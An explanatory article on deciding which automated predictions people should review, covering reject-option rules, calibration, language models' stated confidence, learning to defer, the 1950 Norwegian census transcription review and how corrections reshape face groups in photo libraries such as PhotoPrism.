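At 0.92 the fallible reviewer is still more accurate than the software, but not by enough to justify spending half a minute on the review. At 0.97 the software is more accurate, so the review would add errors no matter how little time it took.

This calculation uses one error rate for every picture, but pictures that are hard for the software are often hard for people too, for reasons that depend on the reviewer and the task. If an uncle gets 40% of the dim pictures wrong, his threshold for them is 0.55, so showing him the picture that scored 0.55 gains nothing.

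The costs can vary too. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives a general form of the rule, in which the system rejects a prediction once its expected loss reaches the cost of rejection. Suppose the family minds a mix-up between the sisters (cost 10) much more than a stranger in Ana's album (cost 1). A picture with probabilities of 0.90 for Ana, 0.02 for Bea and 0.08 for a stranger has an expected loss of 0.28, less than the cost of a check. One with 0.93 for Ana and 0.07 for Bea has an expected loss of 0.70, so the family should check it, although its confidence score is higher. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) also lets the cost of a review differ between inputs. In a photo library, for example, a wedding group takes longer to check than a portrait.

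Like Muric and Minton's formulas, Chow's rule leaves out the effect of a correction on later predictions. If a correction also prevents one later misfiling of the same kind, catching the error saves 20 minutes instead of 10. With a perfect reviewer, the threshold then rises from 0.95 to 0.975. A system that learns from its corrections therefore justifies more checking than one that only moves the picture, provided the corrections prevent later errors.

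### Whether a score of 0.95 means 95%

Chow assumed that the probabilities were known, but *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out that in real problems they usually aren't. If only 88% of the pictures that score 0.96 for Ana are labeled correctly, the rule still accepts them, even though accepting each one loses an expected 1.2 minutes, not the 0.4 that the score implies.

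An inaccurate score does harm only if it puts a prediction on the wrong side of the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a threshold of 0.8, where it makes no difference whether the true probability is above 0.88 or above 0.96. But scores can be off by different amounts for different classes. Predictions of "Grandfather" scored at 0.95 might be right 99% of the time, while predictions of "Ana" with the same score are right only 88% of the time. No single threshold on the scores then gives the best trade-off between errors and reviews. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) proposes a separate threshold for each class, so that the library could ask about Ana at 0.97 and about Grandfather only below 0.80. Hendrickx and colleagues note that separate thresholds need more labelled data.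 The alternative is to correct the scores so that one threshold is enough.

To measure calibration, a developer compares scores with outcomes on predictions whose right answers are known. Say the library has scored 100 faces at 0.95 and got 85 right, and scored another 100 at 0.60 and got 70 right. The expected calibration error sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gaps between accuracy and confidence, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

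$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Both gaps here are 0.10, so the error is 0.10. The mean confidence and the overall accuracy are both 77.5%, so comparing only these averages would not have revealed the gaps. The gap at 0.95 is the dangerous one for human review, because with a threshold of 0.90 the library would accept 15 wrong names when the developer expected 5 based on the scores.

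The result depends on how the developer chooses the bins. The Brier score avoids bins by averaging the squared difference between each confidence score and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A lower score is better. Besides calibration, the Brier score reflects how often the system is right and how well its confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones.

Good calibration alone doesn't help people find errors. A classifier that gives every picture a score of 0.90 and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't be used to choose which pictures to check. Hendrickx and colleagues describe a more direct test, the accuracy-reject curve. A developer takes predictions with known answers, removes the least confident 1%, then 2% and so on, and plots the accuracy of the rest. If the curve rises steeply, the errors are concentrated among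 the low scores. If it stays flat, checking the pictures with the lowest scores finds no more errors than checking pictures at random.

*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper on the limits of language models, names temperature scaling as one of two common repairs for poor calibration. Temperature scaling divides all the raw scores by one number before turning them into probabilities. The developer chooses the number that makes the scores best fit the outcomes on labelled examples kept out of training. For example, if Ana's raw score is 3 higher than Bea's, Ana's probability is 0.95, and dividing the scores by 2 lowers it to 0.82. This can correct the threshold, but with two possible names it doesn't change the order of the pictures, so a misfiled picture of Bea stays in the same place on the list.

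A conformal procedure produces a set of possible names instead of one. The developer finds a threshold that about 95% of the labelled examples meet when scored for their true names. For a new picture, the software keeps every name whose score meets that threshold. It files the picture if only "Ana" is left and asks a person if both sisters are. About 95% of the sets will contain the right name, as long as the new pictures resemble the labelled ones. That rate is an average over the whole library, and it could be much lower for Bea's dim pictures.

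Neither repair is permanent, because new pictures can differ from the ones used for calibration. A developer who calibrates the library on pictures from a beach holiday has little reason to trust the scores it gives to pictures taken in December.

### Language models that state their own confidence

A developer who uses a language model to classify comments or extract data can ask it how sure it is. The answer is generated text and may not match the probabilities the model calculates while writing. According to *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, the model has learned how people talk when they feel sure, which indicates little about how often they are correct.

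How well this works varies widely between models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question three times and gave a probability with each answer. The questions covered spatial puzzles, exact arithmetic, the wording of well-known books, and facts the models could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Someone who guesses at random among four answers and always reports 25% confidence would have a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Five of the models did worse. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, and one human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105.

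The weakest model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. Nearly all its stated probabilities were either near 25% or between 80% and 100%, so raising a review threshold from 0.40 to 0.70 would hardly change which answers went to a person. Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole range and gave its right answers higher probabilities than its wrong ones, which is what a reviewer needs. The questions were deliberately unusual, so the ranking may not carry over to ordinary classification, but the differences are large enough that a developer should test a model before relying on its probabilities.

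In a preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models released in 2024 and 2025 on a wider range of tasks. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard tests and often underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists have long found in people. With a fixed confidence threshold, people therefore check too many correct answers on easy material, while too many wrong answers on hard material go unchecked.

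To vary difficulty without changing the kind of question, the researchers had models estimate a person's age at death from their sex and current age. The models also stated the chance that the estimate was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, which the researchers checked against American life tables. When the estimate had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. A threshold of 0.90 would still have sent most of these answers to a person, whether it was applied to the models' confidence or to the true probability. Overall, models built for step-by-step reasoning had a calibration error of 0.037 on this test, compared with 0.150 for ordinary chat models.

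The confidence that small models state can be useless for choosing which predictions people check. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, trained to follow instructions, state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. The entropy of their output probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones substantially better. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the internal activity of the models it examined contains a well-calibrated estimate of whether an answer is right, but the direction that represents this estimate is almost unrelated to the direction that controls the stated confidence. Adjusting the stated confidence to match the internal estimate improved calibration in every model tested.

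A low stated confidence may be a poor guide to errors even when the model's output probabilities are a better one. A developer who can see those probabilities should compare both measures on labelled examples. As ffrench-Constant and colleagues point out, companies that sell access to their models often don't provide them.

### Learning to defer

A review threshold takes account of how likely the software is to be right, and at most one average figure for the reviewer. Learning to defer goes further by estimating who is more likely to be right about each input. If $s(x)$ is the software's chance of being right about picture $x$ and $q(x)$ is the reviewer's, the picture should go to the reviewer when

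$$s(x) < q(x) - \frac{C_r}{C_e}$$

This is the extended form of Chow's rule, with a reviewer whose error rate changes from picture to picture. A dim picture might score 0.55 for Ana. An uncle who is right about half of such pictures gives a right-hand side of 0.45, which is below 0.55, so the software should keep its own answer. The girls' mother is right 98% of the time, which gives 0.93, so the software should ask her.

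To learn $q(x)$, a developer needs the reviewers' labels for examples whose correct answers are known. A model can then learn what kinds of input each reviewer gets wrong. A hospital or a large moderation team may have thousands of such records. A family doesn't, although the software could have everyone label a few pictures whose subjects are already known.

The developer can train the classifier first and add the deferral rule later, or train them together. Hendrickx and colleagues describe an advantage of joint training for systems that decline to answer. The learning algorithm can leave out the examples that the classifier will pass on and fit the classifier to the rest. But if training assumes that people will handle Bea's dim pictures, it doesn't teach the classifier to stop getting them wrong. The classifier's outputs may be right more often, but someone has to identify Bea every winter.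 If her mother stops answering, the estimate of $q(x)$ is out of date and the errors return.

### The Norwegian census of 1950

*More efficient manual review of automatically transcribed tabular data* (Pedersen, Johansen and colleagues, 2023) describes a project in which people checked many low-confidence predictions. The Norwegian Historical Data Centre had trained a model to read about 2.3 million handwritten occupation codes from the 1950 census, and reported an accuracy of 97%. The codes are mostly three digits long, and the model worked from 7.3 million images cut out of the census pages.

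The team set a review threshold of 65%. Under Chow's rule with a perfect reviewer, that would be right if an error were a little under three times as bad as a check. For practical reasons, the team also wanted to send people fewer than 100,000 images. Working within such a limit resembles another goal in Chow's 1957 paper, minimizing the error rate for a given rejection rate.

The model's confidence score was below the threshold for 82,177 images. The team flagged another 16,156 for other reasons: 2,273 had nonsensical readings such as "t4b", 10,376 had codes that were not on the official list, and 3,507 had codes that were on the list but not in the training data. These checks did not use the confidence score, so they could catch errors that the model made with high confidence. The team used 8,333 of the 98,333 flagged images for tests and a pilot study, which left 90,000 for the main review.

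Seven reviewers, three of them professional transcribers, had a month to check about 13,000 images each. Their screen showed up to 60 images at once, grouped by the model's reading, and they typed a new code wherever the reading was wrong. The percentages in the study refer to different sets of images:

| Out of | Result | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 90,000 reviewed images | Reviewer corrected the model's code | 62.8% |
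| 90,000 reviewed images | Reviewer confirmed the model's code | 31.9% |
| 90,000 reviewed images | Uncertain, unreadable or invalid entry | 5.3% |
| 9,000 images with two reviewers | Reviewers agreed | 86.4% |
| 9,000 images with two reviewers | Reviewers disagreed | 8.9% |
| 9,000 images with two reviewers | At least one marked the code as uncertain | 4.7% |

Reviewers corrected about 56,500 codes. Errors were far more common among the flagged images than they would be in a random sample from a model with 97% accuracy, so the flags had clearly directed reviewers to the part of the census that most needed checking.

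When two reviewers give an image different codes, at least one is wrong, so the average reviewer must have been wrong on at least 4.5% of the double-reviewed images. The true figure could be higher, because two people can agree on the same wrong code. Reviewers were more consistent with themselves than with each other. They each labelled 179 images twice on average, and none changed their answer on more than three. Pedersen and colleagues conclude that one reviewer per image is enough, which is reasonable when the alternative is to check half as many images.

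The 11 most common of the 340 occupations made up 70% of the images. Among the reviewed images, the model misread a larger share of rare codes than of common ones, and it misread every instance of some of the rarest. It most often read 324 as 224, and 333 as 533. The model's tendency to favor common codes therefore explained only some of the errors, since many of the wrong codes looked like the right ones. According to the researchers, several occupations would have disappeared from the official records without the review.

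The model repeats these errors, much as a photo library might keep filing Bea's pictures under Ana. Code 324 is rare, like a great-aunt with only five pictures in the library. But the 100% error rate applies only to reviewed images. It excludes any 324s that the model read with a score above 65%, whether it read them correctly or as 224. The study therefore doesn't measure the error rate for a rare code across the whole census.

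The team also did not retrain the model on the corrected codes, so although the review fixed the records, the model would make the same mistakes on another census.

### What a high or low share of wrong flags means

Other projects have found far fewer errors among the items they flagged. In *Wake Vision*, Banbury, Njor and colleagues (2024) built a set of almost 6 million pictures for training very small devices to detect whether a person is present. To find wrong labels in the validation and test sets, they used Confident Learning, which compares each existing label with the predictions of a model that did not train on that example. The method flags the label if the model gives a different one a high probability.

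| Set | Labels | Flagged | Really wrong | Share of flags that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 18,582 | 632 | 81 | 12.8% |
| Test | 51,282 | 1,672 | 267 | 16.0% |

The researchers had to look at six to eight flagged pictures for each real error, and they decided the method took too much human work to use on the training sets. At the same flagging rate, 5.8 million training pictures would produce about 190,000 flags. The researchers could check around 500 pictures an hour, so one person would need about 380 hours to check all the flagged pictures.

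In Norway, the census reviewers checked a model's least confident readings, each one of many possible codes for an image. In Wake Vision, a flag meant that a model disagreed with a label that came from human-verified annotations, and the label was usually right. Because of this difference, the 62.8% in Norway doesn't mean that the census team had the better method. Flagging disagreements also isn't the only method that gives a share near 13%, since the low-confidence items in the clinical trial check had about the same share of errors.

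Checking can be worthwhile even when only a small share of flagged items are wrong. For the family, an error wastes ten minutes and a check takes half a minute, so finding one error among eight flags takes four minutes and saves ten. By Chow's rule, people should keep checking until the next item has less than a 5% chance of being wrong. A very high share of errors among the flags may mean that the threshold is too low and people have stopped checking while errors are still common.

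The share of flags that prove wrong also says nothing about how many errors the flags missed. Suppose a library has 10,000 pictures, 300 of them misfiled, and the family tries two thresholds:

| Threshold | Pictures checked | Errors found | Share of flags that were wrong | Share of all errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100 | 60 | 60% | 20% |
| High | 1,500 | 240 | 16% | 80% |

The low threshold leaves 240 pictures in the wrong place, compared with 60 for the high one, even though it looks more efficient. For the same reason, Hendrickx and colleagues warn against comparing systems that reject different numbers of items by the share of errors among the rejected items, a measure that favours a system that asks about almost nothing.

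Wake Vision gives a hint of how many errors flags can miss. The corrected labels made up only about 0.5% of the two sets. Banbury and colleagues later paid about $7,090 to have three people label each picture again, then estimated from a sample of 500 that 2.2% of the labels were still wrong. The relabelling may have introduced some of those errors, but the flags had probably missed many of the old ones.

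The census project has no comparable figure. If the model's 97% accuracy applies to the codes it filed automatically, about 66,000 of those 2.2 million codes are wrong, more than the reviewers corrected. If it applies to all 2.3 million codes, including the ones people reviewed, there were about 69,000 errors and the reviewers found most of them. Checking a random 3% of the high-confidence images, as Pedersen and colleagues suggest, would show which estimate is closer to the truth.

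## How corrections change groups of faces

When the girls' mother tells the photo library that a dim picture shows Bea, the software has to update its groups of faces. How many other pictures change depends on what it infers from her answer, and whether the change lasts depends on what it stores.

### Must-links and cannot-links

Researchers usually reduce such answers to two kinds of statement. A must-link is a statement that two items belong to the same group, and a cannot-link is a statement that they belong to different groups. When Google's photo app asks whether two groups show the same person, "Same" is a must-link, "Different" is a cannot-link, and "Not sure" is neither.

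The other commands in a photo app amount to sets of these links. "Merge" is a must-link between every face in one group and every face in the other, so merging Ana's group of four pictures with her group of six links 24 pairs. "Remove" is weaker because it doesn't link the picture to anyone else. Removing Bea's picture from a group with four pictures of Ana amounts only to a cannot-link with each of those four. If the software doesn't store those cannot-links, the next grouping run can put the picture back, because Bea's face is still as close to Ana's as it was before.

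A name adds more constraints than any of these. Once the mother types "Bea", the picture has a must-link with every picture under Bea's name and a cannot-link with every picture under any other name.

Links combine by two rules. If picture 2 shows the same person as pictures 1 and 3, then pictures 1 and 3 also show the same person. If pictures 1 and 2 show the same person but picture 3 shows somebody else, then pictures 1 and 3 show different people, so they have a cannot-link too. If picture 2 has cannot-links with both pictures 1 and 3, those two may or may not show the same person. Shi, Otto and Jain (2017), in *Face Clustering*, build the same requirement into their software, where a grouping is valid only if any two faces that belong together also belong with exactly the same other faces.

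Take four pictures of Ana, A1 to A4, and three of Bea, B1 to B3. Seven pictures make 21 pairs, and six answers are enough to settle them all:

| Pair | Answer | Pairs settled so far |
|---|---|---|
| A1 and A2 | Same | 1 |
| A2 and A3 | Same | 3 |
| A3 and A4 | Same | 6 |
| B1 and B2 | Same | 7 |
| B2 and B3 | Same | 9 |
| A1 and B1 | Different | 21 |

The last answer settles 12 pairs, every combination of an Ana picture with a Bea picture. If an uncle answers "same" by mistake, all 12 are wrong and the software puts all seven pictures in one group. A mistaken "different" does less damage. If he says that A2 and A3 show different people, four pairs of Ana pictures are wrong, and it remains unsettled whether A3 and A4 show the same person as Bea's three pictures.

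With only six answers, the software can't detect either mistake, because no answer contradicts another. A seventh question could expose the false must-link. If somebody looks at A4 and B3 and says "different", the software can detect that this contradicts the chain of earlier answers, but it can't tell which of the seven answers is wrong. Questions that look redundant are therefore useful when the people answering them make mistakes.

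For $n$ pictures of $k$ people, the smallest number of answers that settles every pair is

$$(n - k) + \frac{k(k-1)}{2}$$

which is 10,740 for 10,000 pictures of 40 people, out of nearly 50 million pairs. But only somebody who already knows who is in each picture could choose those 10,740 questions. Without that knowledge, the software may have to compare a picture with one known picture of each person until it gets a "same". With 40 known people, that takes up to 39 questions per picture, or 390,000 for the whole library. No family will answer 390,000 questions, so practical methods start from groups that the software has made by itself and ask people only about the doubtful parts.

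### Strict rules and soft evidence

Inferring links increases both the value of a right answer and the damage from a wrong one. A link inferred from two answers depends on both being right. If each answer has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that both are right is 81%. For a chain of ten answers, the chance that all are right is 35%.

Barr, Bowyer and Flynn (2015), in *Framework for Active Clustering with Ensembles*, tested this on faces from videos and photographs. They simulated a user who answers every question correctly, then repeated the tests with a user who answers wrongly 10% of the time. One method, PCKMeans, adds every must-link and cannot-link that it can infer. With the unreliable user, it produced worse groups than ordinary k-means clustering, which uses no human answers. PCKMeans was weak even when every answer was right, so other parts of its design may be partly responsible.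 Barr and colleagues still recommend inferring links only when the answers are certain to be right, and they cite another team's study that found the same problem in three other methods.

Their own method treats answers as soft constraints, which means that the software can override them. Part of the method scales the distances between faces so that they lie between 0 and 1. It then replaces the distance $d$ between two linked faces with

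$$d^2 \text{ for a must-link}, \qquad \sqrt{d} \text{ for a cannot-link}$$

A must-link makes the distance between two faces smaller, and a cannot-link makes it larger. Suppose the uncle accidentally links Ana with her grandfather, whose face is at a distance of 0.90 from hers. The new distance is 0.81, still large, so the software will probably keep them apart. If he accidentally links Ana with her sister Bea, at a distance of 0.20, the new distance is 0.04, and the software will very likely group the sisters together. Soft constraints therefore protect well against absurd mistakes but much less against plausible ones, such as confusing two sisters.

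Hard constraints, which the software has to obey, can also make grouping difficult to compute when the number of groups is fixed. Deciding whether any grouping obeys a list of cannot-links is equivalent to deciding whether a map can be coloured with a limited number of colours so that neighbouring countries differ. Each colour stands for a person, and neighbouring countries stand for faces joined by a cannot-link. No known method solves this problem efficiently in every case. Barr and colleagues prove that soft constraints don't remove the difficulty, because deciding whether some grouping breaks no more than a given number of them is just as hard. A photo library mostly avoids this problem because it can always add another group.

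Answers can make groups worse even when they are all correct. *Active Clustering with Model-Based Uncertainty Reduction* (Xiong, Johnson and Corso, 2014) cites earlier research in which badly chosen constraints gave worse results than no constraints. For instance, a cannot-link between two faces is awkward when both are very close to a third face that nobody has given an answer about. The software has to group the third face with one of them or leave it ungrouped, and the cannot-link doesn't help it decide.

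### The cost of merging and splitting

Merging groups of faces takes less work than splitting them, and the difference grows with the size of the groups. A person can merge two groups of 200 pictures of Ana with one answer. But if Ana and Bea share one group of 400, separating them by comparing every other picture with one known to show Ana takes 399 answers. Selecting Bea's pictures from a page of thumbnails is faster, but somebody still has to look at all 400.

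*A3S* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example of the difference. The software flagged one of seven groups as possibly mixed. Splitting it into two clean groups took 12 answers, and merging one of those with another group then took a single answer.

Zhang, Kalashnikov and Mehrotra (2014), in *Context Assisted Face Clustering Framework with Human-in-the-Loop*, report that users of photo software would rather merge clean groups than pick the wrong faces out of mixed ones. Companies therefore tend to set their products so that each group contains only one person, even if that person's faces are then split across several groups. In one example, Google's Picasa, an older photo program, split one person's faces into six groups. Apple applies the same caution in the strict first pass of its grouping method.

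A system that can only merge groups cannot repair one that mixes different people. Deng and colleagues compared their method, A3S, with COBRA, which makes many small groups and then merges them according to people's answers. In a test with 1,650 pictures of 100 pedestrians, COBRA improved quickly, but further answers made no difference once it had found all the merges, because it could not split groups. The purity of its groups, meaning the share of pictures that belonged with the majority of their group, was 85%, compared with 98% for A3S.

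A3S reaches the higher figure because it tests a group before merging it. If the faces in a group are widely spread, the software shows a person the face at the centre and one that is farther from the centre than about 70% of the group. If the two faces belong to different people, the software splits the group.

The groups don't have to be perfect for a merge to help. Deng and colleagues measure quality by normalised mutual information, a score from 0 to 1 for how much a grouping has in common with the true one. Suppose two groups mostly show the same person and the purer of the two can be ignored, because the condition depends on the less pure one, with purity $t$. They prove that merging can't lower the score if $t$ is at least 0.7 and the score is already at least

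$$2\,(1.0586 - t)$$

The score has to be at least 0.32 for groups that are 90% pure, which is easy to reach, and at least 0.72 for groups that are 70% pure. So a few of Bea's pictures in Ana's groups don't make merging harmful by this measure, though the merge moves them into a bigger group, where they are harder to spot.

A cautious system that starts with many small groups has to ask people more questions. On 5,600 pictures of 100 people's faces, A3S started with about three and a half groups per person and merged them until it had almost exactly one. That takes about 250 merges, and someone has to confirm for each one that the two groups show the same person. If a family never answers, one person's pictures stay scattered over several groups, but at least those groups aren't full of someone else's pictures.

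### Collisions in PhotoPrism

PhotoPrism, like Immich, is a photo library that people run on their own servers. It has a procedure for collisions, which occur when a face matches one person's group but belongs to someone else, for example when the user has just given the face a different name. PhotoPrism's developer guide *Face Recognition* (October 2026) describes the distances involved.

Each group has a radius, set at the 95th percentile of its members' distances from the centre so that a few outlying faces in a large group don't stretch it. A new face matches a group if its distance from the centre is no more than the radius plus an allowance called the match distance, which is 0.25 for SFace, the embedding model that new libraries use. If Ana's group has a radius of 0.35, faces up to 0.60 from its centre match. When a face fits two groups, it is matched to the closer one only if the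 distances differ by at least 0.01. A face at 0.500 from the centre of Ana's group and 0.505 from the centre of Bea's therefore stays unmatched.

Now Bea's dim picture arrives at a distance of 0.55 and joins Ana's group, and her mother renames it. The developers describe a setting called epsilon, 0.001 by default, as the gap that a resolved collision leaves behind, a strip in which nothing matches. This amounts to pulling the limit of Ana's group back until it falls just short of the disputed face. If $d$ is the distance of that face, the new limit is

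$$d - \varepsilon = 0.55 - 0.001 = 0.549$$

The correction also affects later pictures of Bea. A picture at 0.56 or 0.59 would have joined Ana's group before the correction, but now it can't.

The limit applies in every direction, however, including directions that have nothing to do with Bea. On the toy line from the earlier example, with the centre of Ana's group at 0, the effect is as follows:

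| New face | Position | Limit of 0.600 | Limit of 0.549 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bea in poor light | 0.57 | Joins Ana | Refused |
| Bea in very poor light | 0.50 | Joins Ana | Joins Ana |
| Ana facing the camera | −0.30 | Joins Ana | Joins Ana |
| Ana in profile | −0.58 | Joins Ana | Refused |

The software refuses the picture of Ana in profile even though it is on the opposite side of the line from Bea's. The closer the disputed face is to the centre, the more pictures of Ana the software can refuse. If Bea's misfiled picture had been at 0.30, the new limit would be 0.299, and the software would refuse even the picture of Ana facing the camera.

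The correction also leaves some of the original error in place. A picture of Bea at 0.50 still matches Ana's group, unless Bea has a group of her own that is closer by the required margin.

The collision rule is another form of cautious grouping, because PhotoPrism can recover some of the pictures of Ana that the rule refuses. Faces without a group go through clustering again, where five similar faces can form a new group, or four in a second pass. If Ana appears in profile often enough, she gets a second group, which her mother only has to name.

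This method stops working when two faces are almost identical. If faces with different names are less than twice epsilon apart, or 0.002, the software flags them as ambiguous and doesn't try to separate them. At a distance of 0.0015, setting the limit 0.001 lower would leave only 0.0005 for matches, half the size of the margin. Two people's faces will hardly ever be that close by chance. More likely, the library holds two copies of one photograph, and the girl in it is named Ana in one and Bea in the other. No distance limit can fix that, so somebody has to decide which name is right.

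A separate setting, the collision distance, is 0.05 by default. The developers list it as the minimum distance for discriminating between colliding faces, and it is also the lowest value allowed for the distance at which faces form a group. According to the guide, a wider epsilon would only leave more faces without a match and would not help the software tell the sisters apart. The software therefore caps epsilon at 0.01.

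### Experiments on choosing questions

Several teams have looked for ways to pick the most useful questions. Biswas and Jacobs, in *Active Image Clustering*, choose the question whose answer would change the groups most, on average. For each pair of pictures, their software works out how the groups would look after an answer that differs from the current grouping. It measures the overlap $J$ between the present groups and the new ones by counting pairs:

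$$J = \frac{\text{pairs together in both groupings}}{\text{pairs together in at least one of them}}$$

If the two pictures are in different groups at the moment, the expected change is

$$P(\text{same}) \times (1 - J)$$

Suppose the library has a group of 40 pictures and another of 30, and both may show Ana. Merging them would give $J = 0.50$, so if the chance that they show the same person is only 20%, the expected change is 0.10. Another question is whether one picture in the group of 30 shows the same person as the other group. Moving that picture would give $J = 0.945$, so even with a 50% chance of "same", the expected change is 0.03. The software presents the question about the two groups first, although its answer is much less uncertain. A review threshold would put the single picture first, because it ranks predictions only by uncertainty.

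To estimate the probability, Biswas and Jacobs cluster the pictures 100 times from different random starting points and count how often the two end up together. Xiong and colleagues object to simulating answers this way because if software could predict them well, there would be no need to ask anyone. This goes too far, since a rough probability can show where an answer would matter without replacing it. They also object that simulating so many answers is slow, and the published times support this. With 1,042 pictures, a fast version of the software took about a minute to choose each question.

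Xiong and colleagues prefer to pick one doubtful picture, rather than a doubtful pair, and ask about it until they know where it belongs. Both pictures in a pair may be doubtful, and a person may then say that two blurred faces show the same girl without settling which girl it is. Their method also doesn't need the number of people in advance, because a picture that matches nobody starts a new group, whereas Biswas and Jacobs must supply that number at the start.

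Biswas and Jacobs's largest test used 1,042 pictures of leaves from 62 species. After 3,782 answers, more than three and a half per leaf, the groups' overlap with the true species was 0.82, or about one misplaced leaf per group. A botanist could have named every leaf with 1,042 answers, but the researchers wanted to use people who can see whether two leaves match without being able to name the species. In a family, where everyone knows the sisters' names, typing a name is usually a better use of time.

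They also tried their method on up to 500 pictures of 50 public figures. Faces needed more questions than leaves did, because the software's distances between faces were less accurate. The researchers simulated all the answers from the true labels. They assumed that people don't make mistakes, citing a study in which people compared faces with 99.2% accuracy.

Barr and colleagues dropped that assumption. Their main data came from 28 videos of crowds, filmed with ordinary compact cameras that often had trouble focusing. The videos contained 777 usable face sequences, each showing one of 183 people. Their software makes 16 different clusterings and treats each as a vote. If half of the clusterings put two neighbouring faces together and half keep them apart, the software asks a person.

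They measured success with the F-measure, which combines the purity of a person's group with the share of that person's faces that the group contains. A perfect result scores 1. After 777 correct answers, one for each sequence of faces, the F-measure was 0.95. With 10% of the answers wrong, it was 0.90. More answers kept improving the result, even though the number of wrong answers also rose.

Biswas and Jacobs's method did about as well on the crowd videos when every answer was right. When some answers were wrong, it improved at first but stopped improving once there were too many mistakes. Barr and colleagues trace this to how it chooses questions. It picks the question whose answer will change the groups most, so a wrong answer also changes them most. A developer who expects mistakes may do better with questions whose answers each change the groups a little less.

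The same researchers included 576 photographs taken at a festival for twins, with nearly 100 pairs of identical twins among the subjects. Of all these experiments, this one is the most similar to the example of Ana and Bea. The methods ranked in much the same order as on the other data, and the researchers' own method again did best overall. The simulated users still got 10% of answers wrong at random, but real people would make most of their mistakes on the twins, where a false must-link joins two whole groups.

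Zhang and colleagues worked with real family pictures. One collection had 1,064 faces of 37 people and another, from a wedding, had 1,433 faces of 31 people. Their software lets the user choose a person, such as Ana, and then shows groups that might also be her. It ranks a group by the number of faces that the answer would settle. Write $|C|$ for the number of faces in the group and $S$ for the probability that it shows Ana. If the group has cannot-links with other groups that contain $m$ faces in total, its rank depends on

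$$|C| + S\,m$$

If a group of 30 faces has an 80% chance of being Ana and a cannot-link with a group of 20, it scores 46. It comes before a group of 40 with no links, because a "yes" that the 30 faces are Ana's would also show that the 20 aren't.

Many of those cannot-links require no human effort. Two faces in one photograph belong to different people, unless one is a reflection or somebody has edited the picture, so every photograph of the sisters together gives the software a cannot-link between their groups. For a family that often photographs its daughters together, this may be the easiest way to avoid mixing them up.

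Zhang and colleagues simulated a user who sorted the faces of the ten people with the most pictures. With ten groups on the screen at a time, the software found most of a person's faces within a few rounds, far sooner than if it had shown the groups in random order. When it showed more groups at once, the user had to answer more questions in total, because the software couldn't use one answer to drop another question from the same screen. The researchers report these gains as curves, without figures for a given number of answers.

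Deng and colleagues ran the largest experiment, with 100,000 pictures of 1,469 people's faces. A3S needed 3,100 answers and under two and a half hours of computing to reach an adjusted Rand index of 0.995. This index measures how well two groupings agree on which pairs of pictures belong together, corrected for chance. A perfect score is 1.

| Experiment | Data | Answers | Answers per item | Result |
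|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biswas and Jacobs | 1,042 leaf pictures, 62 species | 3,782 | 3.6 | Overlap of 0.82 |
| Barr and colleagues | 777 face sequences, 183 people | 777 | 1.0 | F-measure of 0.95 (0.90 with 10% wrong answers) |
| Deng and colleagues | 100,000 face pictures, 1,469 people | 3,100 | 0.03 | Adjusted Rand index of 0.995 |

The three scores measure different things, so the table can't show which method is best. The quality of the initial groups probably explains much of the fall in answers per item. A3S asks about whole groups, which works only if the embeddings are good enough to make most groups nearly pure before anybody answers. Deng and colleagues recommend other methods when the features are poor. They also assume that every answer is right, and their software infers further links from each one, a practice that Barr and colleagues found harmful with unreliable users.

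The experiments used simulated users, not people answering questions about their own relatives. The simulation left out boredom, "not sure" answers and the added difficulty of dim pictures. The results show how much a given number of answers can improve the groups, but a real family will probably see less improvement from the same number.

### Which corrections survive regrouping

A library may group its faces again because somebody changed a setting or the developers introduced a better embedding model. Embeddings from different models aren't comparable, so every face needs a new one when the model changes. The statement "this is Bea" is still true afterwards, but a limit of 0.549 around Ana's group is not worth keeping because it measures distance between the old embeddings. PhotoPrism's default radius and match distance also differ between models for this reason.

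A library can therefore preserve a correction only if it stores what the person said separately from the groups it calculated. PhotoPrism's *Face Recognition* page for users, which shares its title with the developers' guide, sets out what each command does:

| Command | Names that people assigned | Automatic groups and matches |
|---|---|---|
| Forced update | Kept | Software matches every face again, and some may move |
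| Migration to a new model | Kept | Software rebuilds them |
| Reset | Kept, unless the user adds an option that deletes them | Deleted |
| Reset that also deletes the detected faces | User has to assign the faces again | Deleted |

If the mother has named Bea's dim picture by hand, it stays with Bea through an update or a migration. The many pictures that PhotoPrism matched on its own aren't protected this way. After a migration, the software has to group them again with the new model, and it could assign a dim picture that she never checked to either sister. The new model may not separate the sisters any better than the old one did.

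PhotoPrism's two guides give different advice on what to do after changing a clustering setting. The developer guide "strongly" recommends a reset to avoid inconsistencies. The user guide recommends a forced update and mentions a reset only for people who want to regroup the whole library. Both advise making a backup first, because a reset can't be undone without one.

A manual correction can also last without affecting how the software groups other faces. If a user turns off PhotoPrism's automatic face detection and marks faces by hand, the software keeps the names on those pictures but doesn't compare the faces with others.

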